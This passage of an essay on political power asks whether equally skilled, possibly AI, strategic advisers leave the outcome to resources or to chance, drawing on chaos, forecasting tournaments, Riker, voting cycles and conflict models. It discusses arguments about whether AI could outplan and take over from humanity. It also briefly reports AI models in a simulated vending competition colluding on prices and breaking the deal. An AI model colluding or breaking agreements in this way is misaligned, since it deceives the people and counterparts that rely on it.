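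The two draws are the only uncertainty in the example. A better planner can't predict a fair draw, so the chance remains unless a spy learns the result before the attack. More resources can reduce or remove it. With a third guard, the defender would never lose, and with nine guards for ten gates it would lose one time in ten. Randomising therefore keeps resources from deciding every case, but it doesn't make them less important on average.

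Hidden information leaves a different kind of chance. Suppose a president thinks there is a 30% chance that the head of the army is planning a coup. Dismissing a loyal general would split the army, and keeping a disloyal one could be fatal. The president's adviser can look for clues in how the general behaves. But a disloyal general with an equally good adviser will behave just as a loyal one would, so the clues will be worthless. The president has to act on the 30% estimate, and the best decision will sometimes turn out badly. This uncertainty is epistemic, since the general knows the answer, but the president can't reduce it against a skilled opponent.

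Some systems would be unpredictable even if nobody were hiding anything. In a chaotic system, small errors in what someone knows at the start grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) worked this out for pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk:

error after n bounces = starting error × 5ⁿ

An error the size of an atom in a ball's starting position grows as large as the disks it bounces off after 12 bounces. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only about four more bounces, because the error grows about fivefold with each one. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), a study for the research group AI Impacts, argues from the same reasoning that even an unlimited intelligence gets only logarithmic returns from better measurement of a chaotic system, and that it can't measure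 anything perfectly. Detailed weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days.

Averages are often predictable even when particular events are not. A planner who can't say whether it will rain on the day of the march may still know how often it rains in May. If political chaos works this way, resources could determine each side's odds of winning, while the actual outcome would depend on chance. But Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the averages also shift unpredictably. In that case, even a perfect adviser could not say what the odds were.

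Whether politics is chaotic in this strict sense is hard to prove. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes chaotic behaviour in single neurons and small networks of neurons, and argues that even the most exact copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second in whatever respects the brain is chaotic. The page also notes that people are often quite predictable. It is unclear whether the decisions that matter in a struggle over a state, such as one officer's choice to fire on a crowd, are predictable. Any error in predicting them would grow if one act of disobedience set off others.

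*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much. Chaos limits all planning, yet people often plan successfully by finding the parts of the world that are regular, and nobody has shown that they have already found most of them. A planner can also control what it can't predict. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Similarly, a government that can't predict where a riot will start may be able to put police on every square. The objection is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes superior planning useless. Controlling noise usually takes resources, so it also gives the stronger side an advantage in the model above.

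### Whether long-range strategy pays

How much noise remains may depend on how far ahead the sides have to plan. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that planning skill helps less as the horizon lengthens. Over a short horizon, a sophisticated method predicts much better than a simple one. As the horizon grows, both become less accurate, until even the best method does no better than a rule of thumb and extra intelligence gives no advantage. They thought that companies and countries reach this point fairly soon because they operate over long time scales and involve many hard-to-predict people.

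They argued against the fear that AI systems would outwit humanity and take over. They compared a firm run entirely by AI with one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expected AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, because an AI chief executive's elaborate long-term plans would depend on predictions that nobody can make. They said their claims were likely rather than proven.

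As evidence, Barak and Edelman used the scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman reasoned that if processing information were the key to leading a company or country, the leaders would come from the very top of the range. AI Impacts suggests instead that leaders also need qualities such as charisma, and that choosing people for those lowers their average score. It also objects that finding the right rule of thumb can itself take great skill. It concludes that the argument shows the gap in skill may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

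If Barak and Edelman are right, equal advice would matter less than either side of this debate supposes. A brilliant strategist would have little advantage in a ten-year struggle, so removing that advantage would hardly change the odds (the bottom row of the table). Their argument is stronger for a long insurgency than for an overnight coup.

The essay reflects the state of AI in 2022. It said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results, had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. It left open whether anyone could build an AI that successfully carries out strategies over years, but assumed for the sake of argument that someone could. AI agents have since begun to run small businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs went from one AI-run vending machine to AI-run stores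 and cafes within a year. In Andon Labs' simulation, three models ran competing vending machines for a year and emailed each other under pseudonyms. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that one model proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and that the best model finished with an average balance of $11,182.

Tests of AI chief executives are harder. *CEO-Bench* (2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated startup for 500 days, in which research takes days to weeks and mistakes show up later as lost customers. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight AI chief executives compete in one market, also for 500 days. Most had negative average returns, and some gained while the market as a whole lost. Agents can now pursue goals over long simulated periods, which makes Barak and Edelman's assumption more realistic.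 But these results don't test their central claim, which is about human leaders with AI help, because Yan and colleagues compared each agent with a reference policy in the same company. Poor returns could mean that long-range planning pays little, that the agents still plan badly, or that eight capable rivals competed the profits away.

Much of the recent progress has been in fields where Barak and Edelman expected it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher found their January 2026 forecasts about AI software engineering much too conservative a month later. Software engineering is a short-term task in Barak and Edelman's sense, even when it takes a person days, because people can test programs soon after writing them.

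### AI forecasters and the limit of prediction

Forecasting tournaments show more directly how much of the future planners can take into account. Participants give probabilities for real events and are scored once the outcomes are known. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, but adds that nobody knows what it is. If AI systems became far better forecasters than the best people, much of what now looks like chance in politics would turn out to result from ignorance.

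AI systems have so far roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Professional forecasters outscored the bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the leads was not statistically significant, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

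Each of these results has weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from superforecasters' predictions that it last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone, although teams do better, and that few of the questions resembled clients' new geopolitical problems. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters. The Metaculus Cup doesn't always attract the best human forecasters, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting firm, compares such wins to "exhibition results".

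Some of the systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), found that 442 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than the market price by 11 August. None had beaten it after correcting for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a system from the developer Cassi AI and the median superforecaster. The prices may already have contained nearly everything that anyone could have known, but this result is only weak evidence of that, because forecasters who rely on the same prices will get similar scores whatever the limit on accuracy is.

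Matching the best people doesn't remove much chance, because they are still often unsure. Even a perfect forecaster would be unsure how a truly random event would turn out. Startups that sell AI forecasts aim to give a probability, not promise a result, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Skill does extend how far ahead people can forecast. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This partly fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that skill would help over a middle range, but it puts part of that range almost a year away. Nobody has yet tested AI forecasters rigorously over several years. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, which is enough time for an election campaign but not for most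 civil wars.

Strategists also need conditional forecasts. A faction deciding whether to call a general strike, for example, has to compare what would happen with and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Strikes may tend to happen when a government is already weak, so a forecast that it will fall if there is a strike doesn't show that the strike would bring it down. The institute is now studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. Repeating this many times would show the range of outcomes. Strategists can't replay a real coup, so they have much less evidence to learn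 from.

These forecasting results do support step 2 of the argument, that skill may become more equal. The winner of the September cup was a bot that one man built in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If strategic advice develops in the same way, a poor movement may be able to afford an adviser about as good as the government's.

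Better advisers may also reduce the noise in the model, because some of the noise people face today is ignorance. Suppose that noise is now 3 and skill is unequal, so that the stronger side wins 62% of the time. Equal advice alone raises this to 63%, but if the same advisers also cut the noise to 1, by predicting or controlling more of what happens, it rises to 84%. The argument that chance still decides therefore depends on how much noise good advisers can't remove, which the tournaments don't yet show.

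### Why the weak side wants noise

Both sides can influence the noise, which the stronger side wants to reduce and the weaker side wants to increase. In the model with equal skill, raising it from 1 to 3 cuts the stronger side's chance of winning from 84% to 63% and more than doubles the weaker side's. Mauboussin told Knowledge at Wharton that the favourite should simplify the game and the underdog should complicate it. He mentioned guerrilla warfare and trick plays in football, and thought that underdogs use such methods far too rarely. A good adviser would tell them to use these methods more often, so giving both sides equally good advice might make struggles less predictable.

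His main example, David and Goliath, mixes a preference for noise with a change in what the contest is about. David refused armour and a close fight, and used a sling. The sling may have made the result less certain, but it also moved the fight to a weapon that David handled well.

The odds-chess programs also looked for complicated positions, but they needed opponents who made mistakes. In politics, a weak side can add noise that even a perfect opponent can't remove. For example, it could attack on a stormy night, or stake its whole army on one battle when a longer campaign would favor the larger army. Such a gamble can help even if it wastes many troops. Suppose it raises the noise from 1 to 3 but doubles the resource gap from 1 to 2. The weaker side's chance still rises from 16% to 25%. The gamble would stop helping only if the gap tripled.

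Economists call a related kind of behaviour "gambling for resurrection". Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and debts of 100, so its owners will get nothing if it closes today. A bet that adds 15 or loses 40 with equal probability loses the bank 12.5 on average. But the owners keep 10 if the bet succeeds and still get nothing if it fails, so they gain 5 on average, while the creditors bear the losses. Political scientists apply the idea to leaders who are losing a war. A ruler who will lose office, and perhaps go to prison, whether the defeat is small or large has reason to fight on when the country would do better to make peace.

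Leaders and their factions may therefore want to take different risks. A general who expects a pension after surrender may prefer to stop, though the troops would fight on. An adviser that plays near-optimally for a desperate ruler may recommend a plan that is terrible for the ruler's supporters. Weak incumbents also gamble. For example, a president whose support is collapsing may call a sudden referendum, while a strong challenger waits for the regular election.

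The stronger side can try to limit the extra noise by guarding the third gate, keeping reserves, moving slowly and refusing battle in bad weather. How noisy a struggle becomes depends on which side can more easily set its terms, and a large lead in resources often helps a side do so. In AI Impacts' pinball example, a skilled player can aim away from the most chaotic parts of the board. A government with plenty of troops may also be able to avoid the most chaotic fights, but a small rebel army may be able to prevent this by striking where the government didn't expect it.

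### Whether luck averages out

Defenders of the resource argument can reply that luck matters less over many contests. If the stronger side wins each contest 63% of the time, and the contests are independent, it will win a majority of 25 contests about 91% of the time. Mauboussin makes the same point about tennis, where a five-set match contains so many points that by the end we mostly know which player is better. A long war with many battles, or a long campaign with many local races, might work the same way.

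This depends on the luck being independent from one contest to the next. If a foreign ally cuts off supplies, the rebels may lose every later battle for the same reason. If one piece of luck affects all 25 contests equally, nothing averages out, and the stronger side's chance of winning a majority stays at 63%, even though the war would look like 25 separate tests of strength.

The most important rejoinder for power struggles is that a single loss may end the series. If losing is final for either side, the first contest decides the outcome, and the weaker side keeps its 37% chance. An incumbent that faces one new challenger after another is in a worse position, because it has to win every time. With a 63% chance of winning each contest, it survives three challenges about 25% of the time and five about 10%, so a strong government could be the favourite in every struggle and still be unlikely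 to last.

Victory may also transfer resources. Suppose the winner takes the army and the treasury, and so enters the next contest as the stronger side, with a 63% chance of winning. The side that started out stronger has a 63% chance of holding power after the first contest, 53% after the second and 51% after the third, by which time its original lead has almost no effect. With noise at 1 the lead takes longer to fade, but the probability is again about 51% after ten contests. The side with more resources is the favourite in each contest, but chance eventually determines which side that is.

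Real struggles differ in how much the loser keeps. A party that loses an election under a working constitution usually keeps its members, its money and its right to stand again, so luck can average out over several elections. A faction that loses a coup may keep nothing, so one piece of bad luck can eliminate it.

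## The case that politics has no fixed set of moves

The second reply is that optimal play requires a known game, and political actors keep changing the game. An adviser could therefore plan perfectly for a game that the other side is no longer playing. Backgammon players cannot predict the dice, but they know every move that each throw allows. People struggling over a government have no such list, because a party may merge with an old enemy, or a court may claim a power that nobody knew it had.

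### Arendt on action

The philosopher Hannah Arendt gave a well-known version of this idea in *The Human Condition* (1958). She divided human activity into labour, work and action. Labour, such as growing and cooking food, keeps people alive and never ends. Work produces lasting things, such as a table. A carpenter pictures the table before starting, knows when it is finished, and can take it apart if it wobbles. Action is what people say and do among and towards each other. For Arendt, to act is to begin something new that earlier events did not determine. She traced this ability to birth, because each person born is unlike anyone before.

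An act also has no natural end. It affects other people who can begin things themselves, so each response is a new act with its own consequences. Arendt called this the boundlessness of action. She thought only a historian looking back could see what an actor had really done. She also criticised philosophers since Plato for treating politics like carpentry, in which someone with knowledge draws up a plan and others carry it out.

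Strategic advice resembles carpentry in this sense, since an adviser starts from a goal and compares ways to reach it. The difficulty Arendt described differs from chance because a president's adviser can put a 30% probability on a coup by a particular general, but can't put one on an event nobody has imagined.

We can't infer from her account who gains from this. She admired the councils that Hungarian workers set up in 1956 without any party planning them, but Soviet troops crushed the uprising within weeks. She also thought people reduce the uncertainty by making and keeping promises, including treaties and constitutions. An election under a settled constitution is therefore closer to a fixed game than a revolution is.

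### Lincoln's question at Freeport

The political scientist William Riker studied how politicians change the game in practice. He coined "heresthetic" for the art of winning by restructuring a choice. *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) contrasts rhetoric, which converts people by argument, with heresthetic, which arranges the situation so that they go along willingly.

One of his best-known cases is a question that Abraham Lincoln asked in 1858. Lincoln, a Republican, wanted the Illinois seat in the United States Senate held by the Democrat Stephen Douglas, and the two men debated across the state. The Supreme Court had recently ruled in the Dred Scott case that it was unconstitutional to limit slavery in the territories, the western lands that were not yet states. Douglas supported "popular sovereignty", which meant letting the settlers in each territory decide. At Freeport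 on 27 August, Lincoln asked him whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before they formed a state constitution.

Either answer would hurt Douglas. If he said no, he would abandon his principle and lose Illinois voters who opposed the spread of slavery. If he said yes, he would anger southern Democrats, whose support he needed to become president. He said yes, arguing that a territory could keep slavery out through "unfriendly legislation" because slavery could not last a day without local police regulations. House Divided, a history project at Dickinson College, quotes the passage.

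Douglas kept his Senate seat, but in April 1860 fifty southern delegates walked out of the Democratic convention because the party would not endorse a federal code protecting slavery in the territories. Bell recounts that fifty-five more joined them some weeks later and that the defectors ran their own candidate against Douglas. Lincoln then won the presidency against a divided party. On Riker's reading, he won by raising an issue that split the larger coalition, without winning over the South.

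Historians dispute how much of this Lincoln planned. Joseph Medill, who edited the *Chicago Tribune*, claimed that he had begged Lincoln to drop the question. He said Lincoln told him after the debate that the answer had cost Douglas the presidency. *Joseph Medill Remembers the Road to Freeport* (Portteus, 2023) collects the evidence against this story. Lincoln had already asked the question so often that Douglas was exasperated with it. Lincoln's advisers had been urging him to be more aggressive, and the historian Allen Guelzo showed that Medill's timeline was impossible. Medill told much the same story in 1875 and 1895, so an old man's failing memory doesn't explain it. Lincoln's law partner, William Herndon, also recalled that the advisers objected, according to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Freeport, August 27, 1858*.

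If Lincoln didn't foresee the split, Freeport is poor evidence that a clever strategist can find such moves on purpose. It still shows that a new issue can break up a majority, whatever the reason for raising it.

### How the electoral college won

Riker's account of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 rests on better records, because James Madison took notes. In June the delegates voted by 8 states to 2 to let the national legislature choose the president. Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson of Pennsylvania led a group that wanted the president to be independent of the legislature. Their first choice was a popular election, but it lost by 9 states to 1 in July and 9 to 2 in August. Riker estimates that at most 17 of the 42 delegates then present favoured it.

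The group eventually defeated the legislature's supporters in four steps:

1. On 17 July a Georgia delegate persuaded the convention to postpone the length of the president's term and to decide first whether a president could serve twice. The delegates removed the ban on a second term. James McClurg then proposed that presidents serve "during good behavior", which in effect meant for life, and Morris seconded him. The proposal lost by 6 to 4, but it made a point. A president who needed legislators' votes for re-election would make deals with them, and the only cures were a single term or a life term.
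2. Two days later the group allied with the small states and passed a plan for electors whom the state legislatures would appoint. Delegates from distant states then complained about the cost of sending electors to the capital, and the convention went back to election by the legislature.
3. On 24 August John Rutledge, who supported election by the legislature, proposed that its two houses vote together. His motion passed but alarmed the small states, which would lose the veto they had through equal votes in the Senate. Morris immediately proposed electors again and got a tie. The convention later gave the question to a committee.
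4. The committee, where Morris's allies were strong, designed the electoral college. Electors would meet in their own states, which spared the distant states the journey. State legislatures would decide how to choose them, which allowed popular election. Each state would have as many electors as it had senators and representatives, which favoured the small states. The convention adopted the plan by 9 to 2, then moved the choice in case of no majority from the Senate to the House.

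The electoral college, the option that won, did not exist when the convention began. A planner could have correctly ranked every proposal under debate in June without considering it. Riker concluded that the set of alternatives in politics is indefinitely large and that politicians constantly revise the ones already under discussion.

Some of his account is guesswork. He suspected that Morris had planned the whole sequence on 17 July, but admitted that nobody could verify this. He also thought that election by the legislature would probably have survived if Rutledge had not made his motion. A well-advised Rutledge might have kept quiet, so the victory depended partly on an opponent's mistake, as in odds chess.

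### Majority rule without a stable outcome

Even when everyone knows all the options, good play may not lead to any particular outcome. Suppose three voters, A, B and C, divide 100 units by majority vote, and each wants as many units as possible. Start with 50 for A, 50 for B and nothing for C. B and C can replace this with 0-60-40, which gives both of them more. A and C can then replace that with 50-0-50, and A and B can replace that with 60-40-0. B and C both prefer 0-50-50 to that, and the voting can go on forever.

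Every possible division of the 100 units loses to another in a majority vote. At least one of the three voters must have a share, and the other two can take it and split it between them. Both gain, so both vote for the change.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the problem extends beyond dividing money. In his model, each voter has a favourite point in a space of policies, where one axis might be taxes and another military spending, and prefers policies closer to that point. Unless the favourite points balance in a special way, every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy. A series of such votes can then lead from any policy to any other, even one that nearly everyone dislikes.

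The power to set the agenda is therefore very valuable, even when everyone has an equal vote. Suppose that 50-50-0 is in force, and A has the right to propose one change, after which voting ends. A can propose 99-0-1. C votes for it because one unit is better than none, and A's share rises from 50 to 99. Perfect advice doesn't help B, who is outvoted, or C, who has no better option. If B had the right to propose instead, B could get 99 in the same way.

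Von Neumann's theorem gives the resource argument only limited support. It gives a single value to a contest between two sides with opposed interests. With three sides, an adviser may be unable to say what a faction's votes are worth without knowing who can make which proposals, and in what order.

Real legislatures usually settle on something, because committees, deadlines and rules about who may propose a motion prevent most possible cycles. Riker expected to find partial equilibria within such rules. He thought he had found a cycle at the convention, but one of its three links was the tie in August, and the votes took place a month apart with different delegates present. *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009), a review of three books about his legacy, describes the political theorist Gerry Mackie as an enemy of Riker. Mackie went through Riker's historical examples and argued that the supposed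 cycles were mostly misreadings of the record. If he is right, endless instability rarely occurs, even though it is theoretically possible.

### Moves that nobody has thought of

In ordinary game theory, players may not know which possibility is real, but they know what all the possibilities are. A card player, for example, doesn't know which cards the opponent holds but knows which cards are in the pack. Games with unawareness also include players who don't know all the moves. These players can't assign even a low probability to a move they are unaware of.

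If politics has no fixed set of moves, near-optimal play means only that a side has chosen well among the plans it has conceived. An adviser can make sure that none of those plans would improve the side's chance of winning by more than ε, but a plan that the side could carry out and has not conceived might improve it by 40 percentage points. The side may also misjudge its chances because its rivals have moves that it has not conceived.

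Consider again the government with one mobile brigade, which it sends to the capital or the port. Its best mix of the two gave it a 69% chance of surviving. Now suppose the rebels think of attacking the power station, which would bring the government down 80% of the time if the brigade were elsewhere. The government keeps playing its old mix, which is still perfect for the old game, and survives only 20% of the time. If it survives and learns from the attack, it can include the power station in its plans:

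| | Rebels attack the capital | Rebels attack the port | Rebels attack the power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade at the capital | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Brigade at the port | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Brigade at the power station | 20% | 60% | 90% |

Its best plan is now to choose between the capital and the power station with equal odds, which gives it a 55% chance. The discovery lowers the government's chance by 49 percentage points while it is a surprise and by 14 points once both sides know about it. How much an invention matters depends largely on how long it stays a surprise and on whether the other side adapts before the struggle ends.

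Players can discover new moves by playing. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, by Neshenko and Ryall, quotes a passage in which the economist Burkhard Schipper calls some games with unawareness "self-destroying", because rational play can overturn a player's view of what the game is. He argues that an equilibrium makes sense as the end point of learning only once players have stopped making such discoveries.

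### When AI strategists stop exploring

Neshenko and Ryall (2026) modelled a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its strategy. Each agent has a catalogue of possibly trillions of business models and a set of theories about what each would lead to. In each period it picks the business model with the best forecast, sees the result, and updates its beliefs. It never sees what the options it rejected would have produced.

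The model's assumptions favor the agents. They update their beliefs correctly, and one of their theories matches the results they see. They still end up in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its forecasts, which are almost perfect for the strategies it uses. Its forecasts for other strategies may stay wrong forever, because it never tries them. New strategies become rare long before the agents have tried everything in the catalogue.

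Neshenko and Ryall illustrate this with two firms that each choose how much to produce. If both hold back, each earns about 1,013 per period, but either could earn 1,125 by producing more while the other held back. Both start out believing that holding back pays best, and they keep seeing that it pays well, so neither ever tries producing more.

A manager can break the pattern by adding a business model that was not in the catalogue. The agents then start learning again and eventually settle into a new routine. The innovator's rivals notice unexpected results, but in the model they keep choosing from their old catalogues. Similarly, political factions with near-optimal advisers could play well within a routine until someone thinks of a move outside it.

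The manager may have good reason not to look. In the model, searching for a new option is worthwhile only if

p × δᵈ × (2w − 1) × s ÷ (1 − δ) > K + F + p × (1 − δᵈ) × V

The left side is the expected gain. p is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the gain per period from a new option, and w is the chance that the market returns to comfortable profits afterwards. The upheaval lasts d periods, and δ is the value today of one unit received next period. On the right, K is the cost of searching, F is the expected loss from retaliation or disruption, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

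With invented numbers, let p be 0.5, δ 0.9, d 2, w 0.8, s 10, K 5 and F 2. The expected gain from searching is 24.3. The cost is 16.5 for a firm whose present position is worth 100 and 35.5 for one whose position is worth 300, so only the first should search. If the same logic holds in politics, a comfortable government has less reason to upset the existing arrangement than an opposition with little to lose. Similarly, Riker thought that the delegates in Philadelphia became inventive when they expected to lose.

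But wealth can also encourage search. The model predicts that firms with cheap capital are more willing to search, because they can afford to wait for the gains. A government with a full treasury might finance a long search that a movement short of cash could not.

In their model, Neshenko and Ryall assume that only people can sense that their list of options is incomplete, which they call their most controversial assumption. In support, they cite the weak results of AI systems on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. Those results are out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the AI model of that name scored 97.5% on the original puzzles. The assumption now needs better evidence, although solving puzzles is not the same as noticing a missing political option.

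### Whether invention is another skill

A defender of the resource argument can reply that thinking of new moves is a skill, so if every side has equally good advice, every side will be equally inventive. *An Intellectual Odyssey*, an article about Riker's career, quotes his 1961 suggestion that legislative strategy might turn out to be a science with coherent rules. If so, an AI could learn them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a journal's special issue, reports early signs that current models can produce plausible strategic options about as well as experienced professionals.

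Political skill also includes judging which option suits the situation. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared language models with people at reasoning by analogy. According to a summary by Technology and Innovation Management, a division of the Academy of Management, the models were better at finding possible analogies but not at matching them to the problem. A political adviser with the same weakness might suggest many historical precedents for a general strike without seeing which one fits.

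A list of all possible motions would not help a political planner much without knowledge of what each motion would do. A defender of the resource argument could deny that politics is open-ended because McClurg's motion was a short sentence in English, and there are only finitely many sentences of that length. In principle they could all be listed, as could all chess positions. But the effect of each sentence would depend on how delegates from Georgia and New Jersey would take it and what they would propose in reply. While the rules of chess determine what a move does to the board, a motion's effect depends on other people, who may not know their own reaction until they hear it.

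Even equally inventive sides would not make the same discovery at the same time. If each side searches independently and has the same chance of success each day, each will be first about half the time. The first side has the advantage of surprise, as the rebels did at the power station. But luck decides which side is first, and the resource argument already has to deal with luck. Equal advice could also make surprises rarer. If both factions consult copies of the same model, the government can ask what a good adviser would tell the rebels and prepare for it. The remaining surprises would tend to come from things only one side knows, such as which colonel has quarrelled with the minister.

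Searching also costs money. Suppose a government spends 7 units on the search and a movement spends 3, and each unit buys the same chance of a discovery. The government will make any given discovery first 70% of the time, so resources would determine the odds here too. If returns diminish, so that four times the spending only doubles the rate of discovery, the government's share falls to about 60%. Even at 70 to 30, the movement would be first to at least one of five discoveries 83% of the time. That may be enough if one surprise can end the struggle, as in a coup that lasts one night, but probably not in a long election campaign, in which the government has months to respond.

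Comfort stops firms from searching for new options, but it might deter a government less than the model suggests. Much of the cost in the formula comes from putting a new option into practice. A government could search for dangerous moves without making any of them, then guard against those it finds, paying for the search and the defenses but avoiding most of the upheaval. A rich government can also keep reserves against moves it has not imagined, though it has to guess how large they should be.

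Agenda control seems to favour those in office even more directly. A government often decides when parliament votes, which bills come first and sometimes when elections take place. In the example of three voters, the right to make the last proposal was worth 49 units to a voter with no other advantage. That right counts as position here, which is a structural resource. Douglas's re-election to the Senate in 1858 is a real example of an advantage from position. According to House Divided, the two parties won almost equal numbers of votes, but the apportionment of legislative seats favoured the Democrats, who re-elected him.

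Holding office gives control only over the part of the agenda that the rules cover. At the convention, any delegate could make a motion, so Morris needed no office to keep reviving the proposal for electors. Outside an assembly, there may be no chair. A president can refuse to schedule a debate on corruption, but can't stop an opposition party from boycotting the election or a bishop from preaching about the missing money. An incumbent gains more from controlling the rules when people reliably follow them. An incumbent who breaks the rules to keep an issue off the agenda also gives rivals a reason to stop obeying them.

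Some moves can't be copied even after everyone has seen them. Lincoln's question worked because Douglas's party contained both southern slaveholders and northerners who wanted to keep slavery out of the territories. Douglas could not have asked Lincoln an equivalent question about slavery, because the Republicans had no southern wing to lose. Strategy-stealing fails here because the larger side can understand the smaller side's move and still find no similar division to exploit. A broad coalition usually contains more disagreements than a narrow one, which gives its opponents more opportunities to divide it. Good advice would help the coalition's leaders anticipate a damaging question, but Douglas might have had no good answer even with perfect advice.

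Open-endedness weakens the resource argument most here, because the richer side remains vulnerable even when it is equally skilled. But open-endedness doesn't always favour the weak. Some moves are open only to those in office, such as adding judges to a court or calling an early election, and a small movement can split too. The idea also becomes empty if every upset counts as proof that someone changed the game. It is useful only if it helps predict where surprises are likely, such as where the rules are in doubt or a ruling coalition is hiding a serious disagreement.

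## Whether optimal play favours the strongest of several factions

In the four-step argument, a power struggle is a fight between two sides, and a lead in resources can only help. With three or more factions, a lead may also give the others a reason to combine against the leader. Even between two sides, the richer one may gain less from its lead than the argument implies, because it has less reason to fight hard.

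### Why the poorer side fights harder

Poorer combatants often improve their position against richer ones. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power and, in his 1991 paper of that title, explained it by the sides' incentives. A poor side can produce little for itself but can win a share of what its rival produces, so it puts a larger part of its resources into fighting.

Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and everything the two produce goes into a common pool. If F₁ and F₂ are their fighting efforts, the first side's share of the pool is

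F₁ᵐ ÷ (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. A side that puts in twice its rival's effort gets twice the rival's share when m is 1, and eight times the rival's share when m is 3.

Suppose a government has 70 units, a movement has 30, and each unit spent on production adds one unit to the pool. With m at 1, the best plan for each side is to put 25 units into fighting, which is 36% of the government's means and 83% of the movement's. The other 50 units go into the pool and the sides split them equally, so under optimal play each ends with 25 despite the government's initial lead. The government has enough units to fight harder, but a 26th unit would raise its share to only about 51% and shrink the pool to 49, leaving it with slightly less than 25.

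More decisive fighting changes this:

| Decisiveness (m) | Government's fighting effort | Movement's fighting effort | Government's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 3 | 36 | 30 | 64% |
| 5 | 38 | 30 | 76% |

In the last two rows, the movement puts everything it has into fighting and still can't match the government. The paradox fails when the government's share of the pool exceeds the 70% of resources it started with, which happens here once m passes about 3.8. Hirshleifer's general condition is that the richer side increases its share only when conflict is decisive enough.

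*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) describes a derivation of this formula in which greater decisiveness (a higher m) means less noise in who wins. If good advisers remove much of the noise from power struggles, they may therefore remove the poorer side's advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such formulas, so it was unclear on which side of the threshold real wars and coups fall.

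The poorer side also needs a minimum of resources to compete equally. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of university lecture notes, covers two nations that spend their own resources to fight over an outside prize. With equal fighting skill, m = 1 and a prize worth 100, each nation spends 25, wins half the time and gains 25 on average. This holds even if one is ten times as rich, provided the poorer nation has at least a quarter of the prize's value to spend. If it has only 9, the richer nation spends 21, wins 70% of the time and gains 49 on average, while the poorer gains 21.

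According to the notes, the tie is almost built into the assumptions, because wealth has no effect on how well a nation fights. If each unit of the poorer nation's effort counts double, because of better tactics for example, it gains 44 on average and the richer nation gains 11. Equal advice would remove that lead by making both nations equally skilled, but the poorer nation would still be level with the richer one.

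People in a laboratory play much as the theory predicts. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Participants' choices were far closer to what self-interested players would choose than to what would have earned the most for both players together. They drifted a little towards cooperation, especially when the same partners played each other repeatedly.

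The paradox narrows the gap between the movement and the government, but in this model the movement never overtakes the government. The movement ends with 25 units, fewer than the 30 it could have produced if neither side had fought. There usually has to be a third faction for the strongest to finish last.

### The three-way duel

An old puzzle shows how this can happen. Three people duel until only one is alive. The weak shooter hits with probability 1/3, the middling shooter hits with probability 2/3, and the perfect shooter never misses. They take turns in that order, firing one shot per turn. Each may aim at either opponent or fire into the air.

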